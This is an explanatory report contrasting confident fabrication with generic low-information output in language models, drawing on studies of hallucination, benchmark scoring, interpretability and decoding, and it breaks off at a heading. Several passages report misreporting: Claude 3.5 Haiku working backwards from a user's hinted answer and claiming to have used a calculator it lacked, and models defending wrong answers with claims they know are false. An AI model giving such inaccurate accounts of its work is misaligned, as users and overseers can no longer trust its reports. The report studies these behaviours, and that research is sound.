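# Confident fabrication and generic low-information output in language models: how to tell them apart

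## What are the two failures, and how do they differ on the same question?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When a fact needed for an answer is missing from the model's training data or from the document it was given, the model can fail in two ways. Confident fabrication is a specific claim that nothing available to the model supports, stated without any sign of doubt. Generic output is text that is safe and often true but would fit many other questions equally well, so it tells the reader little about the one they asked. Researchers mostly study fabrication under the name "hallucination". Work on generic output is more scattered and uses terms such as "bland", "vague" and "slop".

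To compare the two failures, suppose a user asks two models when Edda Varnholt, an invented hydrologist little known outside her field, was born. The correct answer is 3 May 1951. The first model's training data included her obituary. The second model's included only a page from a 1979 conference programme, which listed her as having just finished her doctorate. Of the five answers below, the first model gives the correct one, and the second might give any of the other four.

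| Answer | Text | Grounding | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "She was born on 3 May 1951." | The obituary | High |
| Fabricated | "She was born on 17 September 1946." | None | High |
| Generic | "Her early years gave her a lasting curiosity about the natural world." | None in particular; it would suit most scientists | Very low |
| Abstaining | "I don't know when she was born." | Makes no claim about her | None |
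| Coarse but informative | "Probably in the 1950s, since she finished her doctorate in 1979." | The conference programme | Medium |

Grounding is the support a claim has in the training data, the supplied documents or a tool's result, such as a web search. Specificity is how much a claim rules out, measured roughly in bits. If every day of the twentieth century is equally likely, an exact date picks out one day in 36,525 and provides about 15.2 bits. A decade provides about 3.3 bits. The sentence about curiosity provides close to zero, because it leaves every date as likely as before. The fabricated date is as specific as the true one, at 15.2 bits, but it rules out the right day.

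### Why falsity is the wrong test

A fabricated statement can be true. Suppose the conference-programme model narrows the date to the 1950s, picks a day at random and happens to output the correct one, 3 May 1951. The chance of that is about 1 in 3,650. The answer is still a fabrication, because the model had no information favouring that day over any other. A user who relied on this model for a hundred such dates would almost certainly get only wrong answers. Generic text can also be false. "Like most scientists of her generation, Varnholt spent her career at a university" would fit thousands of people, but it is wrong if she worked for a state water board.

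Researchers on automatic summarisation encountered true but unsupported claims early on. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of what summaries add to their source text is correct. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes a news article that mentioned a London mayoral election without its year, and a model's summary that correctly added "2016". The training data probably supported the year, so it is grounded by the definition above if the model drew on that data rather than guessing, but we can't tell which it did from the summary alone.

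The annotation guide of *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that work from images, shows most clearly how the two axes are related. Its annotators mark a hallucination where the text is inaccurate "or more specific than it should be". For a photograph of an ordinary tropical beach, "This is a beach in Thailand" counts as an error even if the beach is in Thailand. Under the guide, annotators also ignore phrases such as "it might be" and judge the underlying claim. This standard is stricter than the definition of confident fabrication, which excludes clearly hedged guesses.

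*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) still defines hallucination by falsity. It breaks an answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each one against a "reference world model", which is whatever counts as the truth for the task, whether that is a source document, a database or the real world. A further rule covers conflicts between sources. Each claim is judged true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This explains why researchers disagree about the same sentence. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is true in the real world, so whether it is a hallucination depends on which of the two the evaluator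 chose as the reference.

That definition doesn't count the lucky guess about Varnholt as fabrication, because its one claim is true. It also leaves out an unsupported claim that nobody can check, because the claim's truth is unknown. A definition based on grounding includes both, but it is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom search a model's training data. Many studies therefore score false answers as a stand-in for unsupported ones. This works well for obscure facts, where lucky guesses are rare, but much less well for yes-or-no questions, where a blind guess is right half the time.

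### How a model produces an answer

A model's first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training then uses example answers, human preferences or rewards to turn this predictor into a model that answers questions. The basic operation is the same after both stages. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, one is chosen, and the process repeats.

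Decoding is the method of choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random decoding draws one according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the model is effectively greedy, and higher values give less likely tokens more of a chance. Suppose both models are given the words "Edda Varnholt was born in". The obituary model might put 97% of its probability on 1951, while the other might spread its probability over fifteen years, with none above 12%. Under greedy decoding both print a single year in the same plain sentence, so the reader cannot tell which model gave its year a high probability.

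A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. That kind of confidence is a number, whereas the "confident" in "confident fabrication" describes how an answer is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. The conference-programme model could have perfectly calibrated probabilities and still fabricate, because its answer doesn't mention the 12%.

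### The words in use

"Hallucination" was at first a neutral or even approving term. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used it for adding plausible detail to a blurred image, such as a picture of a face. In language research, Liu and colleagues trace it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then extended it to any passage that the source did not support. Researchers came to distinguish "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives what became the standard definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It explains that the term comes from psychology, where a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and that hallucinated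 text likewise reads as though it had a real basis.

Chatbots changed the meaning of "hallucination", since a user who types a bare question supplies no source for the answer to be unfaithful to. The word shifted towards "factually wrong", but its use still varies. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how different fields use the term, found no consistent definition. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, still apply it to text that is incorrect, self-contradictory or made up without a reliable basis, which are three different faults. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they also surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination should be kept apart from expressed uncertainty, but four reported having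 done so in their own work. The survey is small, but it suggests that the confusion comes more from how researchers use the term than from disagreement about how they should use it.

Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) notes that the word does not imply that a model perceives anything and that it carries less stigma. But its technical uses now contradict one another. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a confabulation is an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib answers correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that no rephrasing or change of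 decoding corrects, which excludes the sotorasib error. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" and "fabrication" interchangeably for an answer given without enough knowledge to support it.

"Fabrication" has the fewest competing meanings, and about 40% of researchers preferred it in a survey that Kim and colleagues cite. However, it suggests intent, which the definition above does not require. *AI Hallucinations* uses one version, "fact fabrication", for inaccurate information that is invented, absent from the training data and lucidly presented. In this report, "confident fabrication" also means an unsupported claim presented with assurance, but the claim need not be inaccurate. From here on, this report uses "hallucination" only where a source does.

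Terms for generic output are used even more loosely. Researchers who built conversational systems in the 2010s complained of "bland" or "generic" replies that would suit any remark, and "I don't know" was a standard example. This report instead counts an honest "I don't know" as abstention. "Vague" properly describes a statement with no clear boundary, such as "she was widely respected". "Born in the 1950s" has clear boundaries, so it is coarse but not vague.

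"Slop" is the newest and broadest term. Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society both made it their word of the year for 2025. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define it. Seven mentioned factual accuracy and five mentioned how much information the text carried, and the researchers counted vagueness under the latter. News coverage has used the word both for advice to put glue on pizza and for empty pages written to rank in search results. Because it covers both fabrication and generic output, it is a poor name for either.

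*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to cover both failures. It starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth. Its categories include "unverified claims", confident assertions without evidence; "empty rhetoric", fluent text with no substance; and "weasel words", qualifiers that dodge a firm statement. The first resembles fabrication and the other two resemble generic output, but the fit is imperfect. The paper's example of an unverified claim, that a drone delivery system brings "significant reductions in delivery time", is both unsupported and unspecific. Its example of weasel words, that a product "may" help in "some" cases, could be an accurate report of mixed evidence. Human annotators agreed only slightly when they applied the categories (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is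 chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### What does not count as a failure

When a model abstains, the reader learns nothing about Varnholt's birth date, but does learn that the model can't supply it and that they should look elsewhere. The generic answer provides neither the date nor this warning.

A coarse answer is justified when it is as specific as the model's support allows. "Probably in the 1950s" is justified from the model with the conference programme. From the model with the obituary, it would still answer the question but leave out detail the model could have given. A reader who sees only the answer therefore cannot judge whether it is too coarse. The generic sentence about curiosity is easier to recognise because it reads just as well with another scientist's name in place of Varnholt's.

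A model that refuses a request on safety grounds may still have the answer. If it declines to give a private person's home address, for example, the address may be in its training data or in a document it has just read. The model withholds it because of a rule about what to disclose, so the refusal is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it lacks the facts.

### Mixed cases

Real answers often contain both failures. Suppose a student asks for a short essay on Varnholt's influence. The model writes five paragraphs about the importance of water, the value of careful fieldwork and the debt that later researchers owe to pioneers, and cites "Varnholt and Keller, *Seepage in Raised Bogs*, 1983", a book that does not exist. The essay as a whole is generic, and the only claim a reader could look up, the citation, is fabricated. Fabrication is best judged on individual claims and genericness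 on whole passages, so a single label for the essay would miss one of the failures.

Summaries of research are harder to classify, because a single sentence can be both vaguer and less accurate than its source. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The published conclusion was that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 summarized this as the drug being an effective and safe option for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with placebo, and added the claim that the drug is safe.

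Linguists call unquantified statements of this kind "generics", a term unrelated to "generic output". For example, "Children like sweets" can mean that some, most or all children do. Depending on whether a doctor reads the dulaglutide sentence as a weak or a strong claim, it is either less informative than the original or goes beyond what the trial showed.

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, testing the older models from early 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers coded a text as containing a generalised conclusion if it used a generic instead of a quantified claim, the present tense instead of the past, or a recommendation instead of a description. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one. So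 did 65 of the summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote of them under a plain prompt, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's, 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 19 of Claude 2's, although the Claude models as a group did not differ significantly from the originals. For the full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' versions. Errors in the other direction were rare. ChatGPT-4o, for example, broadened 48 of the medical abstracts and narrowed 3.

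A temperature of 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7, while telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled those odds. These figures are based on wording, so a switch to the present tense counts as a generalisation even where it would mislead nobody. The researchers also judged the conclusions against the original text, without considering whether a broader conclusion might have been warranted. The rates therefore show how often the models broadened a claim, which is more often than they made one false.

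The harm from this widening depends on how people read generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested 18 research conclusions, each in generic, past-tense and hedged versions, on 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Laypeople judged the generics more broadly applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, given the same questions, rated them higher still. Lay readers are therefore more likely to take away the strong reading of the dulaglutide sentence than the weaker one.

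Current models still overstate their sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined long reports with citations from seven systems. For each main conclusion, they gathered supporting and opposing evidence from the documents the report cited, and a model judge scored the mismatch from 1 (none) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the claim is materially stronger or broader than its evidence. Depending on the question set, 23 to 32% of claims scored 3 or more for GPT Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, 45 to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the claims the judge flagged in a validation sample.

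One recurring pattern was scope expansion, in which a system states a result from a particular set-up as a general rule, much as in the dulaglutide summary. Part of the cause was that the systems had hardly read their sources. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and both otherwise worked from search snippets. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the systems to match each claim to its evidence, the share of overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions had nearly as much effect alone.

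## Why do language models invent specific answers?

The model that had read only the conference programme could have answered "I don't know" when asked when Varnholt was born. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining makes some invented dates almost unavoidable, and that the way developers grade models afterwards does little to remove them. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

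### Writing answers and marking them

The first argument turns answering into a yes-or-no test, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is it valid?", of whether a given statement is valid. Half the test statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors picked at random, with each plausible error equally likely. A language model can classify these statements without further training because it already assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it.

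The theorem says that a model writes errors at least about twice as often as it fails this test:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

The proof covers the two possible mistakes separately. If the model accepts an error, it must have given that error a probability above 1/E. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, so the model writes that error more than twice as often as it appears there. Now suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up some share of the training text. If δ is small, the model gives about the same share of its probability to all the statements it rejects. Little of that probability can go to the valid ones, because each receives at most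 1/E, so most of it goes to errors.

A single birthday shows how tight the bound is. Of 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as wrong. Only the true date is misclassified, but it makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is classified as right, so δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

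### Facts seen only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will be asked for a birthday that is missing from its training data. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species logged only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of birthday questions should concern people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A model that has only been pretrained should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

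The errors fall on people the model never read about. Birthdays mentioned only once in its training data indicate how many such people there are, but a model that memorised everything it read would get those birthdays right, including Varnholt's from her single obituary.

The exact bound subtracts some corrections. With N training statements and a once-only share of s, it holds with at least 99% probability that

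error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 appears because each question now has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training data contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only statement about a particular person. With δ at zero, the corrections subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points from 20%, leaving a lower bound of 18.0% on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate in this case is at most 20.1%, so no proof could raise the bound much further. The simple rule needs a very large collection of facts, since with only 1 million statements the same 20% share guarantees an error rate of only 7.7%.

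The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that questions come in the same mix as in training, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse than the bound where these assumptions fail, since real text contains mistakes that a model can copy. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the data helps to predict them. A day and month of birth fit this assumption better than a year of birth, which a model can narrow down if it knows that the person earned a doctorate in 1979.

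The most important assumption is that δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because if scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would improve the model's predictions, training can easily make that change. Post-training can undo this. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

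The theorem allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This model never errs, but its δ is large because "I don't know" appears far more often in its output than in the training text. Such a model can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. The theorem applies to models that closely imitate their training text, including how rarely people write that they don't know something, so it doesn't support the common claim that fabrication is inevitable in language models.

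In this account, models can also make errors when no facts are missing. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contained all the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's mistake to a poor model rather than missing information.

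### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even the 1-in-3,650 guess at Varnholt's birth date scores higher on average than abstaining.

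Suppose two models can each reliably answer 700 of 1,000 questions. On the other 300, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 30 right. The guessing model ranks higher, with a score of 73% against 70%, even though it gave 270 false answers and the other model gave none.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a wrong answer costs k points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average. To make abstaining the better choice below a confidence of t, the average must be zero when p equals t, which gives k = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

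The table applies this to Varnholt's birth year for two models, one whose best guess has a 12% chance of being right and one whose best guess has an 80% chance.

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 12% | Average score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.76 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.52 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.80 | −1.00 |

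Exams for people have long used negative marking, and some earlier tests of language models did too. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. Each question's instructions should state the confidence threshold, because otherwise a model tuned for one penalty loses points under another. Developers should also build the thresholds into the benchmarks they already compete on, since a few specialised tests of hallucination won't outweigh all the others. Responses are still scored only as right answers, wrong answers or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues admit this is incomplete, and it is unclear how many points "Probably in the 1950s" should earn when the question asks for a date.

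"Why Language Models Hallucinate" audits ten benchmarks that featured on influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. An "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4.

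The audit supports the claim about incentives more strongly for some of these tests than for others. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam contain factual questions whose answers a model might well not know. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as to avoid commas, so the model rarely has reason to abstain. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a separate calibration score, though its main score is accuracy.

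### Objections

The idea that scoring rewards guessing wasn't new, as The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* pointed out. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their new contributions are the link to the yes-or-no test and the proposal to change mainstream benchmarks.

A more serious weakness is that the paper includes no experiment showing that a model trained under different scoring fabricates less. Any estimate of how much benchmark scores shape a model's behaviour therefore depends on an inference about what developers optimise. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a blog post about the paper, is more cautious than the paper's abstract and says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers also train models not to guess, despite the benchmarks. Google's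 report on its Gemma 2 models says that training examples that encourage refusals improved factual accuracy, and Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had been getting confidently wrong.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, objects that explaining fabrication by missing knowledge leaves out too much. Models sometimes fabricate about facts they know, one fabrication makes the next more likely, and changing a model's internal representations can reduce fabrication with the same data and number of parameters. These findings are consistent with the theorem, which sets a minimum error rate and allows for other causes. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier work on several of these causes, including the way errors build on one another. But the objection is fair against anyone who treats the count of once-seen facts as a full explanation. A statistical bound also doesn't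 describe what happens inside a model when it answers one question and declines another.

### A signal that a name is familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 for a difference between entities the models know and ones they don't. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded almost only to known names, and others almost only to unknown ones. For example, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same features separated known from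 unknown names across all four kinds of entity, and the clearest ones appeared in the middle layers of the network.

To test whether these features affect the answer, the researchers changed their strength while the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to nearly 100% for every kind of entity, and also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the model's ability to represent this feature sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model fabricate. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

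These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and their effects were weaker in the larger models. The features also affect recall. Some parts of the network retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and they attend more to known names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that attention, even to known names.

The researchers found the features in the base version of Gemma 2, which had only been pretrained, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to the new behaviour of refusing.

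*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of its 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes how that connection works in a larger commercial model. In Haiku, a set of "can't answer" features is on by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that switch them off, and the model answers. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, leaves them on, and Haiku responds that it lacks the information. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" ones, Haiku fairly consistently answered that Batkin played chess.

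The same switch can misfire without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to turn off the default, but the model couldn't recall a paper of his. On this account, a model that had seen Varnholt's name in dozens of conference programmes but never her birth date would be more likely to invent a date than a model that had never seen her name. The evidence for the misfire comes from a handful of closely studied prompts, and Anthropic's method recovers only part of the model's computation.

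Not every model declines by default. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, seems to attempt an answer by default, and a recent date seems to trigger its refusals. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked it 784 questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. Every refusal was on a question about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It never refused any of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, which had probably been in its training data, and it got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, when asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong actor.

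Kazei also tried to turn wrong answers into refusals by changing the model's internal state just before its first word. A strong enough push made every answer open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to be refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the opening words, without changing the internal state, worked equally well. The opposite push turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. Kazei therefore found a control over how the answer begins, separate from what the model knows. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of its refusals under the strongest push and 30 to 40% under gentler ones. All of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, so the results are mainly a reason not to assume that every model shares Haiku's internal mechanism.

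### How one invented detail leads to others

A model predicts each token from the preceding text, including what it has already written. Suppose the conference-programme model is writing a short biography and begins by saying that Varnholt was born in 1946. A school-leaving date in the mid-1960s now fits better than one in the late 1960s, and a retirement date around 2011 fits too. The dates agree with each other, so the biography looks researched, but they all depend on a guessed birth year.

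*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that models will support a wrong answer with claims they can recognise as false. The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then justified it. For example, a model that had wrongly said a number wasn't prime would go on to supply factors for it. When the researchers presented these supporting claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. In those cases the models had the knowledge they needed, but they committed to an answer before working it out and then produced an explanation to fit it. Models that reason before they answer avoid this mistake more easily, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the letter count.

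Anthropic's study of Haiku traced a similar process in the model's internal computation. The researchers gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from 4 and reported 0.8. When the researchers didn't suggest a result, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

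Chakrabarti checked long answers from Qwen3 models claim by claim to measure how errors accumulate. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Errors would also cluster if some topics were harder than others, so the comparison used only answers that contained both kinds of claim. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a single answer can move from an easy part of a topic to a hard one.

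The figures don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable in general. On one set of questions, the smallest model's error rate rose from 63.0% at the start of an answer to roughly 72% at the end, an increase of about 14%. The 32-billion-parameter model's error rate rose from 11.1% to roughly 28%, an increase of about 150%. The larger model was much more accurate throughout, but the relative increase in error rate over the course of an answer grew with model size. A reader who finds the opening claims of a large model's answer correct will therefore tend to trust the later ones too much.

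Chakrabarti also tested whether the cause of this clustering can be interrupted. While a smaller model wrote, a stronger one scored each possible next token. Where the two disagreed sharply, the method lowered the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. Across six models from three families, this cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74%. When the correction applied only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, it still prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors. Some of the benefit may come from the stronger model's knowledge, since its probabilities guide the correction. But the second result suggests that a model can often recover from a first invention if something changes how it continues.

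## Why do language models fall back on generic text?

A model that lacks an answer can also produce text that makes no specific claim. This failure was plainest in the conversational models of the mid-2010s. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles to reply to one line with another. When they asked it what it was doing, what its name was and how old it was, its highest-scoring reply was "I don't know" every time. The next candidates for the question about its age included "I'm fine".

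When a model replies "I don't know" to every question, the reply is generic output rather than abstention, because it doesn't show when the model lacks the answer.

### Why the likeliest reply is a dull one

Researchers trained these models to give high probability to the replies people had actually made. At decoding, the program then searched for the single most probable reply. This search favors stock phrases because the probability of giving a specific answer is divided among many different replies. Suppose that when film characters are asked their name, 60% give it and 3% say "I don't know". Names vary so much that even the most common answer, "My name is John", makes up only 1% of all replies. The most probable single reply is then "I don't know", although characters give their name twenty times as often. Stock phrases are also common. Li and colleagues found "I don't know" in 0.45%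 of the sentences in their subtitles, a high share for such a varied collection.

Random decoding would produce a name 60% of the time in this example, replacing the generic reply with a fabricated one. The name would change from run to run because nothing in the subtitles gives the model a name of its own.

Li and colleagues kept the trained model and changed how it chose among candidate replies. They scored each reply T to a message S by

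log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T|S) is the probability of the reply given the message, p(T) is its probability regardless of the message, and λ sets how heavily to penalise replies that are likely regardless of the message. This is a form of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The table applies the formula to two replies to "What is your name?". The first column of figures gives per-token averages from the paper, and the second is invented for illustration.

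| Reply | Log probability given the message | Log probability whatever the message (invented) | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | −0.91 | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| "My name is Robert." | −1.55 | −2.50 | −1.55 | −0.30 | 0.95 |

The generic reply scores higher when λ is 0, but the specific one overtakes it once λ passes about 0.43. When λ is 1, the score measures how much more likely the message makes the reply, and a message makes "I don't know" hardly any more likely. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) defines a generic reply in nearly the same way, by comparing its probability in the actual conversation with its probability in other conversations picked at random.

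The penalty also fell on fluent sentences, which are likely whatever the message, so it sometimes produced ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied it only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest. In a second version, they generated a long list of candidate replies and re-ranked them partly by how easily the message could be guessed from each reply. On Twitter conversations, re-ranking raised the number of distinct word pairs from 10.7 to 27.0 per 100 words generated. It also raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. The test conversations were selected partly for being interesting, which somewhat favoured the new method.

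Re-ranking can also favor replies that copy the message, as Zhou, Li and Li (2021) pointed out in *Learning from Perturbations*, because repeating a message's words is the easiest way to make it guessable from the reply. When someone asked a model what it had done with a man in the bar the night before, the top re-ranked reply was "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night." The ordinary model replied "Nothing at all", which gives the same information more naturally.

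### When a reward for specificity rewards invention

The reply "My name is Robert" is a fabrication. The same model's candidates also included "My name is John", and for its age they included "Twenty-five", "Five" and "Eight". Li and colleagues picked these by hand from further down the list as examples of more meaningful replies, although "I don't know" was closer to the truth. The examples show that a score for specificity can favour an invented answer, but not how often this happened. Measuring word variety or overlap with human replies would not reveal that a name was invented.

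The formula gives some protection against invented detail. Suppose the conference-programme model is certain that Varnholt was born in the 1950s, and that people in general are equally likely to have been born on any day of the century. Suppose also that the proportions of exact dates and decades in its answers don't depend on who the question is about. The model is then ten times as likely to answer "the 1950s" for Varnholt as for an unknown person, and the same is true of each exact date in that decade. With λ at 1 and logarithms in base 2, both answers score 3.3 bits, so an invented date gains nothing from its extra detail. But an "I don't know" that the model gives equally often for everyone scores zero, so the invented date still scores higher than abstaining. A cruder reward that counted only how much a claim rules out would give the invented date 15.2 bits, far more than the coarse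 answer.

Two of the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 rules for cooperative conversation are that a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires and should not say anything without adequate evidence. Generic output breaks the first rule and fabrication breaks the second. Galetzka and colleagues organise their survey of conversational models around these rules, so they treat informativeness and consistency with known facts as separate requirements.

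### What human raters prefer

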